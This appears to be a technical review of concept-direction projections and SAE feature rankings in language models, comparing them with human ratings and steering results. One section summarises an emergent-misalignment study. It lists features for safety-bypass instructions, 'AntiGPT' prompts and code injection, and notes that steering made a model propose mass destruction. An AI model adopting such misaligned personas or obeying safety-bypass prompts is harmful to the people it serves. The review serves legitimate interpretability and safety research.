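Projections onto concept axes often agree with human ratings, at least for words. The supporting studies project word vectors, or other vectors computed from prompts and stories, not SAE decoder directions. They test whether an axis built from opposite words captures the concept it is named after. Anyone who ranks features along such an axis has to assume that it does.

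### From word embeddings to language models

The method comes from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it. In 2016, Bolukbasi and others found a gender direction by taking the differences between vectors for pairs such as "she" and "he" and finding the main direction in which those differences varied. *Semantic projection* (2018) applied the idea to properties of objects. It ordered animals by projecting their vectors onto a line from "small" to "big", and did the same with lines from "safe" to "dangerous" and from "dumb" to "smart". Such orderings predicted human judgments across many everyday categories, although the embeddings were trained only on text.

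In a language model, a word's vector depends on the layer and the surrounding text, so researchers have to choose prompts and layers before projecting the vector onto a concept axis.

### Ratings and projections

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compares projections with a survey of 1,750 people who roughly matched the US population. The respondents rated 360 words on scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, and the analysis used 32 of the scales. Each person rated only some combinations of word and scale, and each word received an average of 24 ratings per scale.

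Each word's vector is an average of the model's activations on four prompts, taken first over all tokens in each prompt and then over the four prompts. The prompts asked the model to describe the word, give its associations with the word, report what came to mind and define it. Each axis was built from ten pairs of antonyms, such as good–bad and great–terrible. The activations came from layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, where preliminary work had shown clear semantic structure.

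The correlation between the words' projections and their average ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8, depending on the scale. A correlation of 0.8 means that the projections account for 64% of the variance in the ratings, and 0.3 means 9%. The correlations were slightly higher in the small model, and two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

Disagreement among respondents cannot fully explain the weak scales. Even if any two people's ratings of the words correlated at only 0.1, averaging 24 people would give a score with a reliability of 24 × 0.1 / (1 + 23 × 0.1) = 0.73, and a perfect measure would correlate with that score at √0.73, or 0.85. A scale with a correlation of 0.3 therefore probably has a poor axis, or measures something that these word vectors don't represent along one line.

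With 360 words, correlations between unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.05, and even the weakest scales have correlations well above that. But, as with decoder directions, this baseline is too lenient if the vectors differ mainly along a few directions, and Kozlowski and Boutyline do not report results for random axes. The survey also took its words from a 1958 study that chose them because their ratings varied widely, which tends to raise correlations above those for ordinary words.

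An earlier study, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), found much of the same agreement in token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up before any layer has processed the text. It used 28 scales from the same survey and the 301 words that were single tokens. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 in three Gemma 3 models, so the agreement does not require any computation on the word. The later study's higher maximum could come from its deeper layers, but it also used different models and more words.

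Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the test after whitening the embeddings, which makes them vary equally in all directions. The average correlation with ratings fell by about 20%. They conclude that whitening removes meaningful overlaps between the axes. This is plausible, but whitening also stretches the directions in which the embeddings vary least. If those directions are mostly noise, the correlations would fall even if the overlaps were meaningless. In either case, whitening changes the inner product and most of the agreement remains, so most of it doesn't depend on the ordinary dot product.

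### Angles between axes

People who rate something as soft also tend to rate it as kind. Kozlowski and Boutyline tested whether the axes for such related scales point in similar directions. For each of the 496 pairs of scales, they computed the correlation between the human ratings, the correlation between the words' projections onto the two axes, and the cosine between the axes.

Projections can correlate even when the axes are at right angles. If three words have the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), their projections on the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are identical, although the cosine between the axes is 0. In general, the covariance of the projections on axes a and b is

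aᵀ Σ b

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This quantity depends on which words the survey included. The cosine depends only on the axes, so it is the better test of whether the directions themselves are related.

The cosines between axes and the correlations between projections both closely followed the survey correlations. In the token embeddings of Gemma 3 12B, Kozlowski and colleagues found that the cosines correlated with the survey correlations at 0.76 across pairs of scales. For the correlations between projections, the figure was 0.82 using the survey's words and 0.73 using the model's whole vocabulary. Many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3.

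Overlapping word lists could produce some of these cosines. Suppose two lists of ten antonym pairs share one pair. If the difference vectors for all the distinct pairs were equally long and orthogonal to each other, the two axes would have a cosine of 0.1. The test is therefore most convincing for scales whose lists share no words.

Kozlowski and Boutyline then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If the 32 axes were at right angles to one another, each component would explain 3.1% of their variance, and any three would explain 9.4%. For random axes in the small model's 3,072 dimensions, the first three would explain about 11%. In fact, the first three explained more than 45% in the small model and more than 33% in the large one. When they analysed the words' projections onto the axes instead of the axes themselves, the first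 three components explained more than 70%.

Psychologists have found a similar pattern in human ratings since the 1950s. Ratings on dozens of scales mostly reduce to three: evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). In the models, the first component also corresponded closely to evaluation, but the second and third matched potency and activity less well. In the Gemma embeddings, for example, the second component was closer to vibrancy than to potency, with "spicy" and "fiery" at one end and "plain" at the other. Together, the three components still spanned a space similar to the one from the survey.

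The evidence for a shared arrangement is therefore strongest for the good–bad axis. Both studies also found that steering a word along one axis shifts the model's ratings of it on aligned axes, but that result concerns causal effects rather than whether the arrangement is shared.

### Emotions by pleasantness and intensity

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied the arrangement of 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels it. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of other differences between the stories.

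Fear and anxiety had similar vectors, as did sadness and grief, while joy and sadness had a negative cosine. SAE features with opposite labels usually don't have clearly negative cosines. The two findings are compatible because the emotion vectors had the average over all emotions subtracted, while decoder directions have had no such subtraction. Subtracting the average removes what the emotions have in common, just as removing the shared part t of the hot and cold features would leave them exactly opposite.

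The first principal component of the emotion vectors explained 26% of their variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in an earlier human study, it correlated at 0.81 with ratings of valence, or pleasantness. The second component explained 15% of the variance and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues treat the result as a sanity check on the vectors. They do not find it surprising, because they expect that a simple embedding model might show the same structure in the stories, or even in the emotion words alone.

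Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to about 44,000 words in *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They computed emotion vectors from 211,000 labelled texts and fitted a valence axis and an arousal axis to the model's own scores. The words' projections on these axes correlated with crowdworkers' ratings, which were not used to fit the axes.

### The usual cosine between two concepts

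Researchers need many concept directions made in the same way to tell which cosines are unusual, because an axis's agreement with ratings does not show this. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed 1,036 such directions in *From Stories to Features*, mostly for concepts relevant to AI safety, such as honesty versus deception. For each pair of opposite concepts, two language models wrote 1,000 stories per side, in five languages and ten genres. Each story was matched with one from the other side that had the same characters and setting. The direction for the pair is the difference between the average activations on the two sides.

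One of the pairs is warmth against coldness. Its nearest neighbours in Qwen3-8B are empathy against indifference (a cosine of 0.943), emotional availability against withdrawal (0.887) and care against harm (0.850), which shows that it represents warmth between people rather than temperature. The median cosine between warmth and the other 1,035 concepts was 0.163. Cosines between random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions would have a standard deviation of 0.016, so the median is about ten standard deviations above zero.

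A cosine of 0.16 between warmth and a new concept in this set would be no reason to think that the concept had much to do with warmth, because half of the other concepts have a cosine with warmth at least that high. A researcher could easily rule out chance, but the relevant comparison is with other concepts.

The median is positive partly because of how the pairs are written. Reversing a pair, from "honesty against deception" to "deception against honesty", flips the sign of its cosines. The average of all 1,036 vectors points close to a good–bad direction, so the desirable side must come first in most pairs. If the order were random, the median would be near zero, but the cosines would be just as large in absolute value.

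Related concepts were much closer to each other than randomly chosen ones. A group of 67 concepts about warmth and care had an average cosine of 0.60 to 0.65 in the three model families studied, compared with about 0.07 for random groups of the same size.

Scherbakov and colleagues also tested whether close neighbours are different directions or noisy estimates of the same one. They split each concept's stories in half and computed a vector from each half. The median cosine between the two vectors was 0.994 to 0.995, an angle of about 6 degrees, whereas the vectors for warmth and empathy are about 19 degrees apart. For every concept in all three models, the distance to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated error, so warmth and empathy are different directions.

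Both halves contain stories by the same two writers, so this tests reliability and does not show that a vector represents its concept accurately. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared vectors from one writing model's stories with vectors from the other's, the median cosine fell to about 0.87, or 30 degrees. Changing the writer thus typically moves a concept's direction by more than the angle between warmth and empathy. The two concepts could still be distinguishable within each writer's stories if their vectors move together.

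The arrangement of concepts was very similar across models. A typical concept's cosines with all the others had a rank correlation of 0.987 between models. But the models were given the same stories, so some of this similarity may come from the stories themselves.

### First names on a gender direction

Official records can replace human ratings when the concept is the gender associated with a name. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, projected 470 first names onto a gender direction in four models. They derived the direction from nine pairs of gendered words, using activations averaged over 6,000 sentences for each pair, and excluded names from the pairs so that the test would not be circular. To get the name vectors, they inserted each name into the same set of Wikipedia sentences.

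They then trained a simple classifier to predict whether US records list a name mostly for women or mostly for men. It received either the name's full vector, its projection on the gender direction, or its projection on a random direction:

| Model | Full vector | Gender direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
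| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

A single number per name did about as well as the full vector in Llama, better in two other models and worse in Mistral. The full vector can do worse because a classifier with thousands of coordinates and only about 330 training names can fit chance patterns in those names. Comparison with a random direction, a control that the Kozlowski studies lack, shows that the gender direction carries information specific to gender. The projections also correlated with the share of women among people with each name, and with the model's answers when asked whether the name was male or female.

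However, mentioning a nurse in the sentence moved names towards the feminine end, and mentioning a comedian moved them towards the masculine end. A high projection may therefore reflect the context as well as the name.

An and colleagues also asked whether the projection could measure bias. Using more than 12 million prompts, they changed the names in biographies and had the models predict the person's occupation. Feminine names often raised the probability of jobs held mostly by women, and masculine names did the same for jobs held mostly by men. Although a name's projection onto the gender direction is a good measure of the gender it suggests, its correlation with these shifts was limited, and they conclude that using the projection to detect bias reliably "remains challenging".

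### Associations and beliefs

A high correlation with ratings may show only that the model has learned how people write about things. Mosquitoes kill far more people than sharks do, but writers more often present sharks as dangerous. If a model placed "shark" above "mosquito" on a danger axis, the order would match many people's associations but not the actual risk. Raters learn from the same culture that produced the training text, so their agreement with the model cannot show whether it has learned associations or beliefs about the thing itself.

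This objection only slightly weakens the Kozlowski studies' main claim, because their survey was designed to measure associations. Many of its questions, such as whether an army is more beautiful or ugly, have no factual answer. The objection matters more if someone uses a projection to find out which facts a model encodes. A good test would then use items whose reputations differ from the facts.

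Changing the meaning of a text while keeping its words almost the same would also help. Sofroniew and colleagues did this by varying only the dose in a message from a user who has taken Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the projection on the "afraid" vector increased and the projection on the "calm" vector fell. In a related prompt, early layers showed no clear difference between a safe and a dangerous dose, but later layers did. The projection therefore depended on how the model combined the number with its context. This is better evidence of understanding than a correlation over single words, although it covers only a few selected scenarios.

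Vectors built from stories might also reflect vocabulary rather than the intended concept. In the stories by Scherbakov and colleagues, "sorry" occurred in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. A classifier that only compared word frequencies could distinguish the two sides of a typical pair almost perfectly. The researchers replaced the 60 most distinctive words with neutral nouns for ten pairs and recomputed the vectors. Eight of the ten new vectors had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, and the lowest cosine, for a pair about utilitarianism, was 0.78. Most of these vectors therefore depend little on the replaced words, but the stories still differed in less distinctive vocabulary.

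### Good and bad behind other scales

Much of the agreement with human ratings could also come from how much people like something overall. People tend to rate things they like as more beautiful, kind and wise, so projections onto a beauty axis would still correlate with beauty ratings even if the axis measured goodness.

Suppose that ratings of beauty correlate with ratings of goodness at 0.8, and that projections on the beauty axis correlate with ratings of goodness at 0.7. If the axis contained no other information about beauty, its projections would still correlate with ratings of beauty at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is within the range that Kozlowski and Boutyline report. A partial correlation removes this contribution. With x for the projection, y for the beauty rating and z for the goodness rating, it is

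(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If the observed correlation between projections and beauty ratings were 0.7, the partial correlation would be (0.7 − 0.56) / √(0.51 × 0.36), or about 0.33. The axis would contain some information specific to beauty, but much less than the observed correlation suggests. Neither Kozlowski study reports such partial correlations. Their 32 and 28 correlations are also not independent confirmations of the method, because a few components explain much of the variation across scales.

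A good–bad direction is also the largest component of vectors made in other ways. Among the 1,036 concept vectors, the leading component accounted for 23% to 25% of the total squared length, depending on the model. One end was close to earning trust and collaboration, and the other to exploitation. Scherbakov and colleagues also subtracted the average activation on one-star Amazon reviews from that on five-star reviews. The result had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average concept vector, which closely follows the leading component. This overlap is far above chance but still small, so the model represents being a virtue and being a well-reviewed product as related but far from identical.

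The way an emotion vector is built can strengthen the effect. Scherbakov and colleagues object to subtracting the average of all emotions, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, because most emotions in such a set are unpleasant. The vector for "calm" may then mainly express that calm is pleasant, rather than how it differs from anxiety. Comparing calm with a specific opposite, such as anxiety, makes the baseline clear, but calm is also more pleasant than anxiety, so the vector would still partly reflect pleasantness.

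Valence seems unusually easy to find. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) averaged activations on about 50 paragraphs for each of nine emotions, including neutral, and took the main direction of variation among the nine averages. In Llama 3 8B, a positive sentence from a standard sentiment test scored higher on this direction than a negative one 77% of the time, compared with 83% for a classifier trained on 6,920 labelled sentences and 50% for guessing. But the same method did no better, or only slightly better, than chance in seven tests on categories such as types of object. Its success with valence is therefore weak evidence that a similar method will work for an unrelated concept.

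If g is a good–bad axis of length one, a researcher can remove its contribution from another axis u by using

u′ = u − (u · g) g

and scaling the result back to length one. This makes u′ orthogonal to g, so a feature that only writes along g will have a projection of zero. But it may also remove part of the concept, since being kind is partly a matter of being good. A claim that a feature is specifically about kindness needs a high projection on u′. A high projection on u is enough for the weaker claim that the feature points towards things people call kind.

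## Ranking SAE features along a concept direction

A concept direction can rank SAE features the same way it ranks words, using each feature's decoder direction in place of a word vector. The calculation is a single matrix multiplication, even for a dictionary with more than 100,000 features, but finding out why the top features rank so high is much harder.

### The procedure

1. Choose a concept direction from the same layer as the SAE. It can be an axis built from opposite words, the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, or the decoder direction of a feature.
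2. Scale it to length one and take its dot product with every decoder direction, leaving out dead features.
3. Sort the features by the result.
4. Read the labels at both ends and a sample from the middle, preferably without knowing which label came from where.
5. Repeat the ranking with control directions. One useful control pools the prompts for both ends, splits them at random into two groups and subtracts the group averages. This keeps the model, layer and prompt format the same but removes the concept.

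Two directions with the same name can produce very different rankings. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) defines its axis as a model's average activation when it answers as its usual self, minus its average activation when it fully plays other roles. The researchers ranked 240 character-trait vectors, which came from prompts rather than an SAE, along this axis in Qwen3-32B. "Transparent", "grounded" and "flexible" were towards the assistant end, and "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" were towards the other.

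Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis in 31 languages. Its cosine with the English version ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Noise explains little of this variation, since two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969 and two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. If decoder directions were spread evenly through the space, the correlation between their projections on two axes would equal the cosine between the axes. Rankings along the Swahili and English axes would then share only about 14% of their variance (0.378²).

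### Features aligned with harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers traced it in GPT-4o to a small number of SAE features for undesirable personas. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, partly replicated the result in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by ranking decoder directions.

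The researchers fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same medical questions and recorded the activation at the last token before the answer. They subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's to get a shift vector, which served as the concept direction. They computed its cosine with each of the 131,072 decoder directions of an SAE for the original model and kept the top 200.

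To interpret the top 200, the researchers had Claude label each feature from passages that activated it strongly and score its relevance to misalignment. They also steered the model with each feature and measured the effect on its answers to 32 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. They then picked ten relevant features at layer 11 of Llama and ten at layer 15 of Qwen, including these:

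| Model | What the feature responds to | Cosine with the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Toxic or discriminatory speech, especially in role-play prompts | 0.134 |
| Llama | Opposites, including prompts that ask for an "AntiGPT" | 0.119 |
| Llama | Instructions to bypass safety rules and act unethically | 0.081 |
| Llama | Deliberate nonsense | 0.080 |
| Qwen | Sarcasm | 0.141 |
| Qwen | Villains in fiction | 0.083 |
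| Qwen | Hopelessness and despair | 0.082 |
| Qwen | Code injection attacks | 0.077 |

None of the twenty features is specifically about medicine, although the training data and the questions were. All their cosines exceed about 0.07, the maximum expected from random directions in a ranking of this size, though the lowest do so only narrowly. The cosines are still small, and most of the shift lies in other directions. The sarcasm feature accounts for 2% of the squared length of Qwen's shift, and if the ten Llama features were at right angles to one another, they would together account for 11% of Llama's.

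The ranking was stable when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. In Llama, the three top-200 lists shared 145 features, including all ten selected ones. In Qwen, they shared 158, and nine of the ten selected features appeared in at least two lists. Three unrelated lists would almost certainly share none. The runs all used the same SAE, so they show that the shift is reproducible but don't show whether another SAE would produce the same features.

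Steering partly supported the labels. Steering with the Llama feature for unethical instructions made the model propose mass destruction, and steering with the nonsense feature made it give absurd advice. Setting all ten selected features to zero made misaligned answers considerably less frequent but did not eliminate them, and the text stayed coherent. The study does not report the effect of setting ten other top-200 features to zero, so it is unclear whether the labels identified the features that mattered most.

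The researchers also fine-tuned the models on good medical advice. The selected features rose less than they did after bad advice, but still surprisingly strongly. The researchers suggested, with very low confidence, that the original models strongly suppress these features and that any fine-tuning slightly weakens this suppression.

Even the difference between good and bad advice comes partly from selection, because the researchers chose features that aligned with the bad-advice shift. A fairer test would be to choose features using one bad-advice run, then compare a second bad-advice run with the good-advice run on those features.

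The researchers point out another weakness of the multiple-choice test, which is that a feature that only makes the model more likely to answer "A" could appear to affect misalignment. Swapping the order of the options would expose such features.

The ranking reduced 131,072 features to a list short enough to read, and some features on the list affected the model's behaviour. This is a good result for a screening method. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues recommend using rankings by activation strength as a first pass before causal tests, and the same advice fits rankings by cosine.

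### Reading a feature through the vocabulary

The output vectors that a model uses to score possible next tokens provide tens of thousands of ready-made directions. Let γ(t) be the output vector of token t. After applying the model's final normalisation to a decoder direction dᵢ, a researcher computes

sᵢ(t) = γ(t) · norm(dᵢ)

These scores rank the features for a given token, or the tokens for a given feature. A feature's top tokens can serve as its label, without the need for example texts.

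Liu and Deng tested how often such labels are coherent. To pass, a feature's ten highest-scoring tokens had to have similar spellings and embeddings, and its scores had to concentrate on a few tokens. Averaged over layers, about 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. A separate language model, which was not given the results, largely classified the same features as coherent (a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

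These percentages depend on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features passed each criterion by construction. But in Gemma, coherent features were most common in early and late layers over a wide range of cutoffs.

A feature without coherent tokens may still have a specific function. Liu and Deng also multiplied decoder directions by the weights that the next layer's attention heads use to decide which tokens to look at. They identified features that should make a head concentrate on a few targets, and confirmed this by removing them. The median effect of these removals on the head's attention was 43 to 2,161 times that of removing a comparison feature. Ranking features along any word's direction could miss this kind of function.

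Every feature has a nearest token, even if the match is meaningless. *VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared decoder directions with the input embeddings of GPT-2 Small. In a standard SAE, the cosine between a feature and its nearest token was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 token embeddings, each with 768 dimensions. A random direction would have a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of that many random vectors. By this measure, a typical feature is no closer to its nearest token than a random direction would be.

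*VASAE* then added a term to the SAE's loss that rewards each decoder direction for being close to some token embedding. With this term, between 89% and 94% of features in layers 0 to 10 had a cosine of at least 0.8 with a token embedding. Reconstruction was as good as before, and the SAEs with and without the term both explained 96.5% of the variance on average. So in this case the activations did not determine whether decoder directions should align with token embeddings. The SAEs had about 65 features per dimension, which leaves a lot of freedom, and smaller dictionaries may have less. A feature's token name can therefore come from the training objective, and *VASAE* warns that the name does not explain the feature.

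Output vectors belong to the last layer, so applying them to a middle layer requires accounting for the layers in between. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change at a middle layer affects the final activation, averaged over many prompts, and applies the output vectors to the result. When Yoo and colleagues used it on the assistant axes, the tokens at the assistant end were nouns related to assistance. Those at the role-playing end were mostly Chinese literary terms, perhaps because role-play resembles fiction. It is useful to read both ends, since a reader would not guess the literary terms from the name "assistant axis".

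### Why a feature with an unrelated label can score high

For example, the Qwen feature for code injection has a cosine of 0.077 with a shift caused by bad medical advice, although hacking websites has little to do with medicine. This result has at least four possible explanations, and each needs its own test.

The model may represent the two as related, perhaps because both involve harming someone who trusts a system. If so, strengthening the code feature while the model answers medical questions should make its advice worse. It should also do more damage than equally strengthening a feature whose cosine with the shift is near zero.

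Alternatively, the two may occur together in text without being related in meaning. For example, a forum that hosts hacking tutorials may also host bad health advice. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measures the correlation between a feature's strengths and those of the features most active alongside it in a reference corpus. A researcher could test for co-occurrence by calculating the same correlation between the code feature and features for bad advice, and across the whole dictionary, then checking how well the correlations predict the cosines. If the code feature's cosine is much higher than its correlation predicts, co-occurrence is probably not the main reason for the high cosine.

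A third possibility is that the feature and the concept direction share a component that has nothing to do with the concept. It could be the average activation, a direction for frequent tokens, or a direction for formatting. The persona study measured activations just before the answer, and the researchers suspect that this position favoured features for what the model is about to say. Measuring the shift at other positions would test this. The good-advice model provides a further control. If c is the effect of any medical fine-tuning, the two shifts are

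Δ_bad = c + m, Δ_good = c + g

where m and g are the effects specific to bad and good advice. Subtracting one shift from the other leaves m − g. If the code feature falls far down a ranking along this difference, it owed its place to c. For word axes, the equivalent is to use antonyms with similar frequencies and to remove the average activation before ranking.

Finally, the SAE may have mixed one concept into the direction of another. Suppose the model represents scarves and warmth as orthogonal unit vectors s and w, but the SAE learns 0.99s + 0.14w for its scarf feature. The feature then has a cosine of 0.14 with warmth, as high as the top feature in the Qwen table, even though the model's own scarf direction has a cosine of 0. Absorption and hedging, two known faults of SAEs, can produce such mixtures.

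A researcher can test for mixing by estimating the scarf direction without an SAE, from pairs of passages that differ only in whether they mention a scarf, and computing its cosine with the warmth direction. Training several SAEs of different sizes would also help, because a mixture caused by one SAE should not appear in all of them. The choice of SAE may affect which features are found. In the persona study, an SAE trained only on general text, without conversations, surfaced substantially fewer misalignment-relevant features in the same Llama model.

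### A feature's direction and its usual contexts

A feature can also seem to belong near the top of a ranking because of the features that accompany it. The projection x · u of an activation x on a concept direction u is the sum of each active feature's strength times its cosine with u, plus the contributions of the decoder's offset and of whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Consider a made-up sentence about an evening at home in winter, with four active features:

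| Feature | Strength | Cosine with warmth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarves | 5 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Fireplaces | 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Cosiness | 2 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Wool | 2 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

The features contribute 2.5 in total, and 2.0 of that comes from features other than the scarf feature. If scarves usually appear with these other features, the scarf feature's contexts will be high on the warmth axis, even though its own direction has only a small component along that axis.

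This gives two ways to place a feature j on an axis. Its own-direction placement is dⱼ · u. Its context placement is the average of x · u over the tokens where the feature is active, compared with the average over all tokens. The two can have opposite signs. For example, if the scarf feature had a cosine of −0.1 with the axis, it would contribute −0.5, but the sentence would still score 1.5.

The encoder determines which contexts activate a feature. If the model's activations were normally distributed with covariance matrix S, the average activation over contexts with a given projection onto the encoder direction eⱼ would differ from the overall average by a multiple of Seⱼ. The average position of feature j's contexts along the concept direction u would therefore depend on u · Seⱼ, which involves the encoder direction and the statistics of the text but not the decoder direction.

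Labels describe contexts, so they should agree better with context placement than with own-direction placement. The subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) draws a similar distinction, between a label that names "an activation regime" and one that names "a causal axis". When a label seems out of place in a ranking of decoder directions, the label and the cosine may both be correct. A study should therefore report both placements, and recalculate context placement after subtracting the feature's own contribution, fⱼ(x) (dⱼ · u).

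Features with low cosines can also combine to point along the concept direction. Suppose the concept direction is (1, 0) and two features have directions (0.3, 0.95) and (0.3, −0.95). Each has a cosine of only 0.3 with the concept, but at equal strength their sum points exactly along it. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) raises this problem for tracing how features in one layer produce a feature in another. Two features can together activate a third even if each has a low cosine with it, and a ranking of single features would miss this.

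### Passing a steering vector through an SAE

A researcher could also pass a concept direction through the SAE's encoder and see which features activate, instead of comparing it with every decoder direction. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed that the result is misleading. They built a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, from the difference between Gemma 2 2B's average activations on contrasting answers. They then passed this vector and a vector of zeros through an SAE. Four of the five strongest features were the same for both, with similar activations. The strongest feature's activation was 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros.

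The cause is the encoder's offset. The strength of feature i is ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ), so an input of zeros still activates every feature whose cᵢ is positive. Activations on ordinary text contain a large constant component, which the offset cancels. A steering vector made by subtracting one average activation from another lacks this component, but the encoder still adds the offset. Making the vector longer does not help, because it does not restore the missing component.

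The encoder also discards negative changes. Of the features that were active on either set of answers, 51.2% were stronger on the negative set. The steering vector should reduce these features, but an SAE cannot give them a strength below zero. A reduction in one feature can also appear as an increase in another. Feature 14004 was strong on the negative answers, and feature 3517 was rarely active on either set. Their decoder directions have a cosine of −0.82, so moving away from the first moves towards the second, and the SAE gave feature 3517 a positive strength.

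A ranking by decoder cosine avoids the offset and allows negative values, but it can still confuse such pairs. Suppose fine-tuning or a change of prompt changes the average strength of each feature i by Δfᵢ. Ignoring reconstruction error, the projection of the whole shift Δ on feature j is

Δ · dⱼ = Δfⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Δfᵢ (dᵢ · dⱼ)

If feature 14004's activation falls by 1 and no other feature changes, feature 3517 still gets a projection of 0.82. A feature can also score high because several close neighbours became more active. The high cosines in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* therefore do not show that the selected features themselves became more active.

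Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the activations for each prompt separately, then subtracting the feature strengths. This way the encoder receives only ordinary activations and the differences can be negative, but each difference contains the errors of two reconstructions. OpenAI's study of GPT-4o used a similar approach, comparing average feature strengths before and after fine-tuning. It also found features for sarcasm and for prompts that make a model play an evil persona. This agreement makes it less likely that the persona features in Llama and Qwen are an artefact of ranking by cosine, although the models and SAEs were different.

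Other methods bypass the original encoder. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of a model that processes images and text, searches for a small set of decoder directions whose weighted sum points along the concept vector. The number of directions needed indicates how compactly the dictionary represents the concept. Mayne and colleagues caution that when decoder directions are nearly opposite, the same vector can be decomposed, and therefore interpreted, in different ways.

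*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a new SAE on the steering vectors themselves, without a decoder bias and without first subtracting the vectors' mean. Each reconstruction then combines only learned directions, and the SAE is used on the kind of input it was trained on. But the directions are new, so researchers have to interpret them from scratch.

### Human ratings and whole rankings

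No published study appears to have checked a full ranking of decoder directions against human ratings. The evidence for words does not show whether such a ranking would match the ratings, and even for words, agreement depends on the concept. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 with ratings of pleasantness but only 0.23 with ratings of intensity.

The closest work on SAEs is *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They predicted human ratings of pleasantness and intensity from how strongly SAE features activated on 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words. Features active on emotion words in both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the full set of features did. Features not active on emotion words in either language did significantly worse.

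These results show that feature strengths carry information about emotion, but they do not test projections. The strengths come from the encoder, and the prediction method learned from the ratings how to use each feature, so a feature for joy could help predict pleasantness whatever direction its decoder vector points in.

The same data could also be used to test decoder directions. If a word's rating follows its projection on a pleasantness axis u, the decoder equation implies that the rating is roughly a constant plus a multiple of Σᵢ fᵢ (dᵢ · u). A linear regression of the ratings on feature strengths should then give each feature a weight roughly proportional to its cosine with the axis. Weights would be unreliable for features that are usually active together, so the comparison should group these features or leave them out. A strong correlation between the remaining weights and cosines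 would be good evidence that the ranking follows human judgements of pleasantness.

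## Steering experiments: whether alignment predicts effects

A direction can match human ratings, or put sensible features at the top of a ranking, even if the model never uses it. Steering tests whether the model responds to it. For any unit vectors a and b, adding αa to an activation changes its projection on b by exactly α(a · b). Experiments have to test whether the model's behaviour on the concept behind b also changes in proportion to a · b, and the answer depends on which behaviour researchers measure.

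### Spillover between rating scales

Kozlowski and Boutyline tested this with their 32 axes, which came from prompts about antonyms, not from an SAE. They asked Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B whether they associated a word, such as "piano", more with "soft" or "hard". They began the model's answer with "I find piano to be more" and compared the probabilities of the two antonyms as the next token. Then they repeated the question while adding a different axis, such as ugly–beautiful, to the activations. The change in the probability of "soft" is the spillover from beauty to softness. In their illustration, steering "piano" towards beautiful makes the model more likely to call it soft.

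They added the axis only at the tokens of the rated word, which appears once in the question and once in the answer. The model chooses between "soft" and "hard" at a later token, so the edit could affect the rating only if later layers carried the changed information forward to that token. The added vector therefore could not directly raise the score of "soft". The vector was 0.33 times as long as the activation it was added to, which was enough to change answers without making them incoherent.

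Spillover closely followed the cosine between the axes, in direction as well as size. This is good evidence that the angles affect the model's behavior, at least for word ratings. A stricter test would also measure the slope. If the softness rating depended only, and linearly, on the word's projection onto the softness axis, steering along an axis with a cosine of 0.3 to softness would have 30% of the effect of steering along the softness axis itself. A correlation between cosine and spillover cannot show this, because it would be just as high if the effect were 10% or 60%.

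Some of the spillover may come from the good–bad component that many of the axes share. Removing that component from all the axes and repeating the experiment would show whether the remaining cosines still predict spillover.

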